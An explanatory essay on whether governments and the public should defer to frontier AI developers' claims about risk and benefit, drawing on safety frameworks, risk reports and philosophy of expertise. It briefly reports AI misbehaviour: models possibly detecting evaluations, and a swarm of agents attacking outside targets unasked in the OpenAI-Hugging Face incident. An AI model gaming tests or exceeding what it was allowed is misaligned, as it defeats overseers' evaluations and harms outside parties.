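# Whether AI developers' claims about risk and benefit deserve deference

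## What developers claim and what deference would mean

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini; Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies compete with them. Industry leaders have warned that the technology carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm on the scale of mass death, society-wide damage or human extinction. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement to that effect. All three companies have kept building the technology, and they defend that choice with risk-benefit claims, which are statements that the expected benefits of building or releasing a system justify its risks.

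Governments and the public have to decide how much weight to give developers' claims about risk and benefit. Developers know more about their own models than anyone else does, but they also have a conflict of interest because they gain from one answer.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the benefits of the tools his company had released so far vastly outweighed the risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), expects large gains in medicine, science and poverty reduction, and thinks that careful building can make the risks "very small". He calls a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely.

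The companies' technical documents go into more detail. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level. A risk report is the developer's own assessment of the dangers its models pose and the safeguards in place. A system card is published with a particular model and describes the tests run on it. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but lawmakers have since built on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

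### Four questions inside one claim

"The benefits justify the risks" bundles together answers to four questions:

- Harm: how likely is it, and how bad would it be?
- Benefit: how large is it, and how likely?
- Safeguards: how well do they work?
- Acceptability: is the trade acceptable to the people exposed to the risk?

Claims about harm, benefit and safeguards concern matters of fact, even when the facts are hard to establish. Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on values and on who has the standing to decide for others. Risk managers in older industries already separate some of these questions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages: analysts estimate a risk's likelihood and consequences, someone compares the estimate with criteria fixed beforehand to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and mitigation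 reduces the risk until it is. The order matters because an organisation that sets its criteria after seeing the estimate can choose criteria that the risk already meets.

The international standards behind those stages define risk differently. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A company could therefore manage risks to its own objectives well, as ISO 31000 understands them, and still expose outsiders to more danger than they would choose.

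Amodei argues that asking whether AI's benefits are worth its risks treats the probability of disaster as fixed, when the risk depends on the choices of the people who build the technology and the societies that govern it. He is right that nobody can estimate the harm without specifying the safeguards. But this makes the risk harder for outsiders to judge, because it depends on how carefully a company trains, tests and restrains its models, and outsiders see little of that work.

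A bare statement that benefits exceed risks also leaves out the baseline the developer is comparing itself with. Amodei says that the idea behind Anthropic was to leave the world in less danger from AI than it would have faced without the company. Suppose the industry would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe without the company and carries a 9% risk with it, with the company's own models accounting for three percentage points of that risk. The company could truthfully say that it has made the world safer even while a critic truthfully says that it is imposing a 3% risk of catastrophe on everyone, because the two are using different baselines.

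### One release: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is a model pursuing aims or taking actions its developer did not intend, as "low". The company treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. It also finds the model far from able to replace its research staff, and sees no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. It adds that external testing supported this last finding.

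The "low" rating for Claude Opus 5.5 indicates more risk than an earlier rating did. Two months before, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cited the company's assessment that a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, posed "very low" alignment risk. The rating had changed by the September 1 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The sentence rating Opus 5.5 gives no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether "low" means one chance in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, a difference that largely determines how serious a catastrophic risk is.

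Anthropic sets out its reasoning in its August *Risk Report* (2026) as a chain of eight claims. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm in expectation, and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its defences would prevent a catastrophe, so its argument depends heavily on the "very unlikely" estimate. Anthropic supports that estimate with experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained the models in question, and its alignment tests. Two of these four, each taken alone, support only "somewhat unlikely". One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than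 it believes, which would weaken the evidence from the tests in particular.

The report also predates the model. It covers the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and Anthropic carried the report's rating over to Opus 5.5 based on newer tests. That may well be reasonable, but anyone who relies on the September "low" rating relies on both the August argument and a further judgement that the new model is similar enough for that argument to apply.

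Developers say much less about benefit than about risk. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic reports gains to customers: the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5, one tester used it to move 680,000 lines of code in under a day, and it succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts to cut a web application's loading times. Anthropic expresses larger hopes elsewhere, for instance on the page introducing its safety framework (2026), which mentions faster scientific discovery and a revolution in healthcare. Neither the customer gains nor these larger hopes show how much of the larger good this particular release brings about or brings forward, which is the figure a risk-benefit comparison needs.

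Anthropic reports mixed evidence on its safeguards. Opus 5.5 carries the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models, and the company had found no critical-severity jailbreak, meaning no serious way of tricking the model past its restrictions. But Anthropic also discloses that when testers ran the model as an agent without the extra protections that customers' versions have, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In its August Risk Report, the company also admitted that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, an admission The Next Web put in its headline. Testing a filter shows how robust it is, but not how consistently the company applies it.

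The decision to release the model included a judgment that its risk was acceptable. Nobody asked the public whether the model's benefits justified a "low" risk of catastrophe, and no rule required anyone to. People who never use Claude face the same risk from a misaligned model as subscribers do, but benefit less from it.

### Who does the weighing

Of the three best-known frameworks, Anthropic's deals most openly with benefits. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, in force since July 8) requires the company to explain in each Risk Report "whether, and if so why" it believes that benefits justify the risks it has identified. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each model. The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees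 can elect some of the directors.

The procedure changes when the company relies heavily on the argument that its own systems add little to a danger its competitors create anyway, which the policy calls marginal risk analysis. The board and the Trust must then both approve the report, and the company must describe its competitors' safeguards, the benefits of carrying on, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. These rules date from the February 2026 rewrite of the policy, in which the company dropped its earlier pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

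Anthropic's policy sets thresholds of capability, such as the point at which a model could give significant help to amateurs making chemical weapons, but no level of overall risk above which benefits stop counting. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or on which safeguards would then be enough. In terms of the stages that Ziosi and colleagues describe, the company has left part of the criteria for acceptance until after the analysis. This had already caused difficulty in February 2026, when Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company wrote that a confident "no" required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

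OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) bases the release decision on risk. A model that reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical" capability must also have such safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it publicly acknowledges the adjustment. The test does not explicitly include benefits, but they probably affect what counts as "sufficiently" minimising risk,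 since it is hard to say how much remaining risk is tolerable without some idea of the benefits.

Google DeepMind did mention benefits when it introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, saying that its plans for safeguards should take into account the overall balance of benefits and risks. Under the February 2025 version, a model that reached what the company calls a critical capability level could go on general release only after a corporate governance body had judged its safety case adequate. A safety case is a written argument that the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large deployments inside Google. Google's own bodies conduct the reviews, so, as at the other two companies, the people who decide whether a risk is acceptable work for the developer or sit on its boards.

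### What deference is

One way for an outsider to defer to an expert is to let the expert's verdict replace the outsider's own reasons. Joseph Raz illustrated this with an arbitrator in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Two people who submit a dispute to arbitration expect the arbitrator to weigh the reasons on both sides, and once he has ruled, they are supposed to act on the ruling and stop weighing the reasons themselves. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), arguing that when I have good grounds to think someone is more likely than I am to get a question right, her belief should replace my own reasons on the matter. One practical argument for this is that if a forecaster is right nine times in ten and I am right six times in ten, I will usually do worse by overruling her whenever my own hunch is strong.

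Jennifer Lackey, among others, rejects the view that an expert's word should replace a layperson's own reasons. She treats the expert's word as evidence, often very strong, that a layperson should add to everything else they know. Someone who has set aside all their own reasons has no way to notice that the authority has gone badly wrong.

Deferring to an AI developer, in the sense that matters here, means adopting its judgement in place of one's own, without working out how much that judgement should count as evidence. Treating the judgement as evidence is weaker than deferring, and how much weaker depends on how the developer behaves. Suppose an outsider thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the developer reports "low risk" for 95% of safe models. If the developer would also report "low risk" for 10% of dangerous models, the outsider should lower her estimate to about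 1.2% after such a report. If it would do so for 60% of dangerous models, she should lower her estimate only to about 6.6%. These figures are invented, but they show that a "low risk" report is stronger evidence of safety when the developer is less likely to issue one for a dangerous model.

Anthropic, at least, does not ask for permanent deference. It writes in its policy that the best system would probably be one in which third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. But a government can defer in practice to a developer it does not believe. An official who thinks a developer's risk estimate is far too low, but has no power to stop the release, ends up with the same outcome as one who trusts the estimate completely.

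### Goldman's five tests

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001) how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree when she cannot follow either's technical reasoning. He proposed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. He designed these for disputes over facts, so they apply better to some parts of a risk-benefit claim than to others.

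Laypeople often cannot check an argument's premises, but Goldman thought they could still learn something from watching the debate, for example by seeing whether one side keeps answering objections while the other cannot. This works best where a developer sets out its reasoning in full. Critics can challenge the numbered claims about harm and safeguards in Anthropic's August report, except where the company has redacted the details. So far there is little argument to follow about the benefit of a particular release. Acceptability is unusual because a layperson can judge the arguments about it without first choosing an expert.

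Goldman showed that experts who would agree with another expert whether or not that expert was right add no evidence, however many of them there are. Developers' leaders largely agree that the benefits of building AI justify the risks, but their agreement is weak evidence because people who concluded otherwise would be unlikely to found or run these companies. Agreement from researchers outside the industry is stronger evidence about harm, but it is evidence about safeguards only if those researchers have seen the safeguards for themselves.

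Third-party appraisals, such as degrees, prizes and professional standing, can show that a developer's staff know how to train and test models. That knowledge helps them judge safeguards and the more technical questions about harm. It helps much less with judging benefits, where the relevant knowledge may belong to doctors or economists, and no credential qualifies someone to decide what risks other people should accept.

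Evidence about a developer's interests is relevant to all four questions. A developer earns money from a release, so it has a motive to estimate the harm low and the benefit high, to trust its safeguards, and to judge the tradeoff acceptable. An outsider who knows this has grounds to discount the developer's reassurances, but she can't work out the true figures from the motive alone.

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence available to a layperson. Someone who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Claims about near-term benefits often become checkable in this way, as do claims about safeguards when someone breaks one or an incident exposes a gap. A track record is weaker evidence about catastrophic harm. If a developer released 30 models without disaster, and each carried the same independent risk, the record would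 rule out only a risk above about 10% per release, at the usual 95% confidence level. Because each model is more capable than the last, the record supports even less than that. A track record also cannot settle whether a risk was acceptable, since a safe outcome would not show that the people exposed to the risk had agreed to it.

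## The case for relying on developers' judgement

Few people argue outright that governments should leave it to AI companies to weigh the technology's risks and benefits. But the companies' leaders do defend their own judgement, and if their defence holds up, outsiders have good reason to rely on that judgement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the fullest defence in his November 2026 essay. OpenAI has added an argument about how society adapts to new technology, and leaders of both companies stress what people would lose by waiting.

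### Risk as something builders control

Amodei started out as a biologist looking for treatments for disease, and moved into AI in 2014 because he expected it to speed up that work. He soon came to think AI was also dangerous, and wondered whether to work in the field at all. Part of his answer was that the risk depends on how people build the technology rather than on a roll of "cosmic dice".

Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon, for example, depends on the developer's safeguards and how well it tests them. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei adds that well-built AI may be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If he is right, developers have more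 influence over the risk than anyone else, and a government that wants to keep the risk small should want careful companies to build AI.

These examples support the claim that choices affect the risk. Showing that some available set of choices would make the risk "very small", as Amodei says, takes a further argument. A surgeon's skill changes a patient's odds, but some operations are dangerous even when the best surgeons perform them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, objects in his reply to the essay that Amodei asserts this step without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But he finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can safely build far more capable systems, or why the company would realise if it could not. Amodei's promise to stop if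 he ceased to believe in safe building gives little assurance unless the company would notice the problem in time.

Other critics offer their own estimates. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) reliably do what its builders intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are more pessimistic. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a web page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that no team using anything like modern methods could build superintelligence without causing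 a catastrophe.

Amodei gave a partial answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that researchers had little to gain from extra time in 2023, because studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are good enough subjects that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a prediction about research nobody has done yet, and Anthropic's August risk report doesn't settle it because the report concerns existing models.

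Part of this disagreement is about who has the burden of proof. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued for limited rules until there was stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". Mowshowitz puts the burden on the builders, writing in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. Two people who agree on all the evidence about today's models could still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about whether danger or safety has to be proven.

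Under competition, developers may also expose the public to more risk than they would if they made the best choices open to them. In a Davos conversation published by the World Economic Forum in 2026, Amodei said that things may go wrong if companies build AI poorly, or race so fast that there are no guardrails. In September he warned that commercial incentives could drive such a race to the bottom.

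### The Race to the Top

Careful work at one company would do limited good if its rivals were careless. Amodei calls his solution a Race to the Top, in which a responsible company puts pressure on the others to match it. He says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

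Amodei gave some examples in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Anthropic funded research into the inner workings of AI models for years before it had any commercial value, and published all of it. It was also the first company to adopt a responsible scaling policy, and he said the others followed within months. Before any of this was well known, Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months, partly to avoid setting off a race.

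The scaling policy is the best of these examples. According to Anthropic's own review, as Mowshowitz summarises it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the policy got OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. The delay of Claude is a counterexample, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime and the race began without Anthropic.

Competition can also lead a careful company to weaken its commitments. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and it now says it would not pause unless it had a significant lead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). In Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic also conceded that its policy had failed to produce agreement on how much risk particular models pose. Rivals had copied the form of the policy, but a company can publish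 a framework without reducing its risk by much, and outsiders can see the framework far more easily than what the company does in practice.

Amodei admits to a "real tension" in his strategy, because a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field. He believes that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, and says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and the other towards superintelligence. That would be worthwhile if the best current practices were nearly good enough, but Mowshowitz considers them "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the harm from the extra speed outweighs the benefit of better practices. He also points out that Amodei thinks a company can improve its rivals' practices from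 second place, though less powerfully, which weakens the case for being first.

### Whether anyone could stop

If one company stopped, others would probably continue. Amodei made a broader version of this argument in January. He called even a substantial slowdown untenable because the method for building powerful AI was so simple, and the rewards so great, that authoritarian states would continue if every company in the democracies stopped. In November, he argued against a halt because of the same worry about authoritarian states, the size of the benefits, and his belief that people can build AI safely.

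The claim about feasibility has some merit. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. But in a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times, they warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever kept going while others paused could take the lead. Politics also makes a pause harder. In September, Donald Trump rejected calls for the United States to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today's *'No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness'* (2026).

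Still, what is feasible depends partly on what powerful people and companies push for. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because money shapes how new technologies develop, and regulation changes where the money is. Any pause would need the agreement of a few companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, so when their leaders call a pause infeasible, they make it slightly harder to achieve.

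Amodei's own position has changed. By September he was calling on the industry to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Both reasons make a slowdown more urgent but no easier to arrange, which suggests that his view of what is feasible depends partly on how much he thinks is at stake. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026), he kept the firm condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

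Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume the work only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the American lead allowed. He accepts Amodei's worry about authoritarian states but sees it as a reason to negotiate before concluding that negotiation is hopeless.

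Mowshowitz asks whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party, which separates the worry about China from Amodei's other reasons. The blogger Scott Alexander had already asked Amodei the same question. The fear that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first is no reason to oppose a pause that binds them too, so Amodei would have to rely on the benefits of AI and on his belief that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would still oppose a full pause on those grounds, and wants him to say so. The November essay does not answer the question. The answer matters because a reader who rejects the claim that people can build AI safely might otherwise accept Amodei's conclusion based on the argument about China alone.

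### Release as a way of preparing society

OpenAI argues that releasing AI widely and in stages, a strategy it calls iterative deployment, helps society protect itself. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that people need to contend with each new level of capability, understand it and work out together what to do next. He traces the idea to GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI hesitated to release because of fears he now calls misplaced.

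The argument depends on how AI progresses. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI says it once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, people could only prepare by rehearsing. If progress is continuous, they can learn how to make the next system safe by studying the present one in use. Releasing systems also gives people defensive tools. Altman wants developers to use AI to find and fix flaws in critical software, and he wants society to prepare countermeasures that would work against any new pathogen. He adds that OpenAI must also make the systems themselves safe.

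This works well for harms that appear early and on a small scale. If criminals start using a model for fraud, banks can study the attempts and improve their checks before the next model arrives. It works less well if the first serious failure is a catastrophe, because people may have no chance to learn from it. Defences also take time to build. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay for the OpenAI Foundation, that society took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades for electricity, but has only years for AI.

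The public also cannot adapt to dangers that arise before release. The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own testing. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (2026), Altman acknowledged in September that companies' earlier safety frameworks had focused on the release of finished models and paid less attention to what happens during development. OpenAI now writes a safety case before any training run that it expects to substantially increase a model's capabilities.

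The resilience argument favours a slower pace than the industry has kept. If society needs time to absorb each level of capability, a developer could release its current model widely and wait before building the next one. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted something close to this in June, when they called for an international body that could slow frontier development so that resilience and safety could keep up. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) observes that the proposal is in tension with the same post's goal of building an automated AI researcher.

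### What insiders know

Developers can test a model months before anyone else sees it, inspect the data they trained it on, and read internal reports of incidents that never reach the press. In September, for example, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Someone who had used only its public products probably would not have known that this was necessary. Zagzebski's argument for deference is therefore strongest on questions about how a particular model behaves.

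A developer's estimate of a new model's risk may be the best available and still be badly wrong. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that nobody really knows what a model can do until a million people are using it. Researchers and government institutes can test it beforehand, he said, but they cannot prove that it will never behave in a certain way, as engineers sometimes can with ordinary software.

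A developer's inside knowledge is also mainly about its own company. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) says that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. This is a problem for developers who claim that others would build dangerous AI anyway. To support that claim, they need to know how their rivals would behave without them, and they have much less of an advantage over outsiders on that subject.

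A company can also share what it knows. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with roughly the access employees have, which would let them form a judgement from much of the same evidence. If outsiders defer to developers mainly because developers have seen more, they will have less reason to defer as their own access improves.

### The cost of waiting

In his September essay, Amodei says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He mentions that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors learned to cure it, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that medicine has already dealt with many of the simpler diseases, and that he hopes AI will help with complicated ones such as cancer, Alzheimer's and schizophrenia.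 If he is even partly right, more people would die if AI were delayed, and a government that considered only the risks of going ahead would ignore those deaths.

His timetable is an uncertain forecast. In 2025 he gave perhaps a 70 or 80 percent chance that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within about two to four years, and he noted that the physical world would still restrict what such systems could do. A treatment also has to work in patients, however quickly an AI system proposes it.

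Even if AI's benefits would be large, the harm from delaying them has to be weighed against the harm a delay could prevent. Suppose AI would lead to treatments that saved ten million lives a year, and a slowdown postponed them all by two years. The delay would lead to 20 million deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about eight billion people, so the slowdown would, on average, save more lives than were lost if it reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Amodei believes an extra year or two could "greatly" reduce the risk, which presumably means by much more than that. The figures are invented, and the result would change if a slowdown merely let a less careful developer take the lead. But they show why someone can believe Amodei's medical forecasts and still want AI companies to slow down, as he now does.

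### Joining the race and defending it

A company may be right to join a race that is already under way even if the race is not worth its risk. Amodei's arguments about influencing rivals, and about what others would build anyway, support taking part. To defend the race itself, he needs its benefits to outweigh its risk.

An example with invented numbers shows how one of the two conclusions can be true while the other is false. Suppose that a catastrophe would destroy 100 units of value, and that advanced AI would add 5 units if all went well. A careful company's participation lowers the race's chance of catastrophe from 12% to 10%. A slower, coordinated programme has a 2% chance of catastrophe, but its benefits are worth only 4 units because they arrive later.

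| Course | Chance of catastrophe | Gain if all goes well | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds advanced AI | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Race without the careful company | 12% | 5 | −7.6 |
| Race with the careful company | 10% | 5 | −5.5 |
| Slower, coordinated development | 2% | 4 | +1.9 |

The careful company improves the world by 2.1 units when it joins the race, but the race is still worse than having no advanced AI, and much worse than coordinated development. If the company's entry spurred its rivals on and raised the chance of catastrophe to 13%, joining would be a mistake too, which is why the tension Amodei admits to is so important.

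Someone who values the benefits more highly can use the same reasoning to defend the race. At a 10% risk, the race breaks even against building nothing if success is worth about 11 units. At a 25% risk, success must be worth about 33. Yudkowsky and Soares say Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation at 10 to 25%. They think the true danger is much greater, but they write on the page accompanying their book that even if Amodei is right, people should be "scrambling" for an alternative to both never proceeding and charging ahead. They say a company that feels forced to charge ahead because others are doing so should be begging world leaders to end the race.

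The companies have moved some way towards this. Amodei's call to pace the frontier and Anthropic's support for being able to pause are both attempts at a third option. OpenAI now wants shared safety standards so that companies which take more care do not fall behind, and says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. So the dispute is now largely about how much to slow down, and here the gap is wide. Anthropic has agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that applying this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that even the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for legislation would delay it by only about two months. These are median results from an uncertain model, but they fall far short of the year or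 two that Amodei hopes to gain.

People can support careful companies without defending the race. Scott Alexander, as Mowshowitz summarises him in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks a global pause would be best and that people should work for one. But he expects the attempt to fail, and worries that the outcome would then be worse if the most safety-minded companies and employees had already quit. Mowshowitz also wants a pause but disagrees with him about quitting.

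A company deciding whether to build has to take much of what its rivals do as given, but a government can change the rules for every developer in its territory and negotiate with other states. So even if Anthropic is right that the world is safer with it in the race, that gives a government little reason to let the race go on as it is.

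## The case for discounting developers' reassurances

Outsiders would have reason to discount an AI company's reassurances even if everyone who worked there were honest, because a sincere developer can still give the public too rosy a view of its plans. The company may have far less to lose than the rest of the world. Its founders may have gone into the business because they were more optimistic than the people who stayed out. And people tend to find reasons to believe what is in their interest. None of this depends on whether AI companies hide the danger, as some critics say, or play it up as marketing, as others do.

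### What a firm can lose

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion is considering an AI project. That size is realistic, since Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If the project goes well, it will earn the firm $200 billion and bring the public another $600 billion in benefits. But there is a 1% chance that it will go wrong and do $100 trillion of damage, nearly what the world economy produces in a year.

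The firm has a 99% chance of gaining $200 billion and a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, which is all it is worth and so the most it can lose. On average, it gains $188 billion. Society, including the firm, has a 99% chance of gaining $800 billion and a 1% chance of losing $100 trillion, so on average it loses $208 billion. If the chance of disaster were 0.1%, both would gain on average, the firm $199 billion and society $699 billion.

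With these figures, the project is good for society only if the chance of disaster is below about 0.8%, but good for the firm at any chance up to almost 17%. If the chance is between those two figures, the firm could truthfully report that its expected gains exceed its expected losses, and everyone else would still have reason to object.

The firm also has little reason to find out how dangerous its project is. Suppose it thinks the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, and a study could show which is right. The firm would go ahead either way, so the study is worth nothing to it. Society would want to cancel the project if the chance were 1%, so the study is worth $104 billion to society on average. A firm that skipped the study could then sincerely say it had no evidence of the higher risk.

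The example leaves out the people who run the firm, who would also die in a catastrophe that killed humanity. They have a much stronger reason to be careful than the firm's finances alone would give them. But each has only one life to lose, and many stand to gain far more from success than an ordinary member of the public.

Firms can also build too little, because they receive only part of the benefit they create. In the example, the firm receives a quarter of the benefits. If the project carried no risk of disaster but cost $250 billion to build, the firm would lose $50 billion and so wouldn't build it, even though society would gain $550 billion. Uneven stakes alone therefore don't show that AI companies build too much. That depends on whether the harm they impose on others is larger than the benefit others receive.

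This is a good reply to anyone who thinks private companies always take on too much risk. It is less useful for judging reassurances, because companies have no need to reassure the public about projects they have abandoned. They offer reassurances about the projects they want to pursue, and if one of those is a mistake for society, the mistake is building too much. The same reasoning suggests that companies will spend too little on safety research, since rivals and the public receive much of its benefit.

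### Why the optimists build

Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use his story to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, the person who takes it is likely to be someone who overestimates its value. They show that this happens even if everyone cares only about the common good and nobody is biased towards optimism.

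Suppose that a new kind of AI system would do more harm than good, with a true net value of −1. Ten firms estimate that value independently. Their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds of the estimates fall within two points of the truth. Each firm has a 31% chance of a positive estimate, and if every firm with a positive estimate builds the system, there is a 97.5% chance that at least one will do so. The firms that build it expect it to be worth about +1.3 on average.

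An outsider who asked only those firms would probably hear from about three, all of which had sincerely and independently concluded that the system was worth building. She would need to ask the other seven to learn that most firms had concluded that it was not. Bostrom and colleagues notice a similar problem with a vote among everyone able to act. Some people are unable to act only because they had already decided that the project was a bad idea and never developed the means, so leaving them out biases the vote in favour of the project. In AI, those people would include researchers who considered starting a company and decided that it was too dangerous.

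Bidders at an auction face the same problem, because the highest bidder has often overvalued the item. Sensible bidders allow for this by offering less than they think it is worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate a similar correction for an example in which projects are as likely to be good as bad and the errors in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 1. If four people can each act alone, they do best when each acts only on an estimate above 1, rather than above zero. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest simpler remedies, such as holding a majority vote or following existing laws, which let people go along with the group while still disagreeing with it.

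The curse weakens when firms share their evidence or make the same mistakes. Frontier developers hire from the same pool of researchers and read many of the same papers, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. The table gives the chance that at least one of the ten firms builds the harmful system. In the middle column, half the variance in the firms' errors comes from mistakes they all share.

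| How the firms decide | Independent errors | Half-shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 97.5% | 76% | 31% |
| All act on the average estimate | 6% | 25% | 31% |

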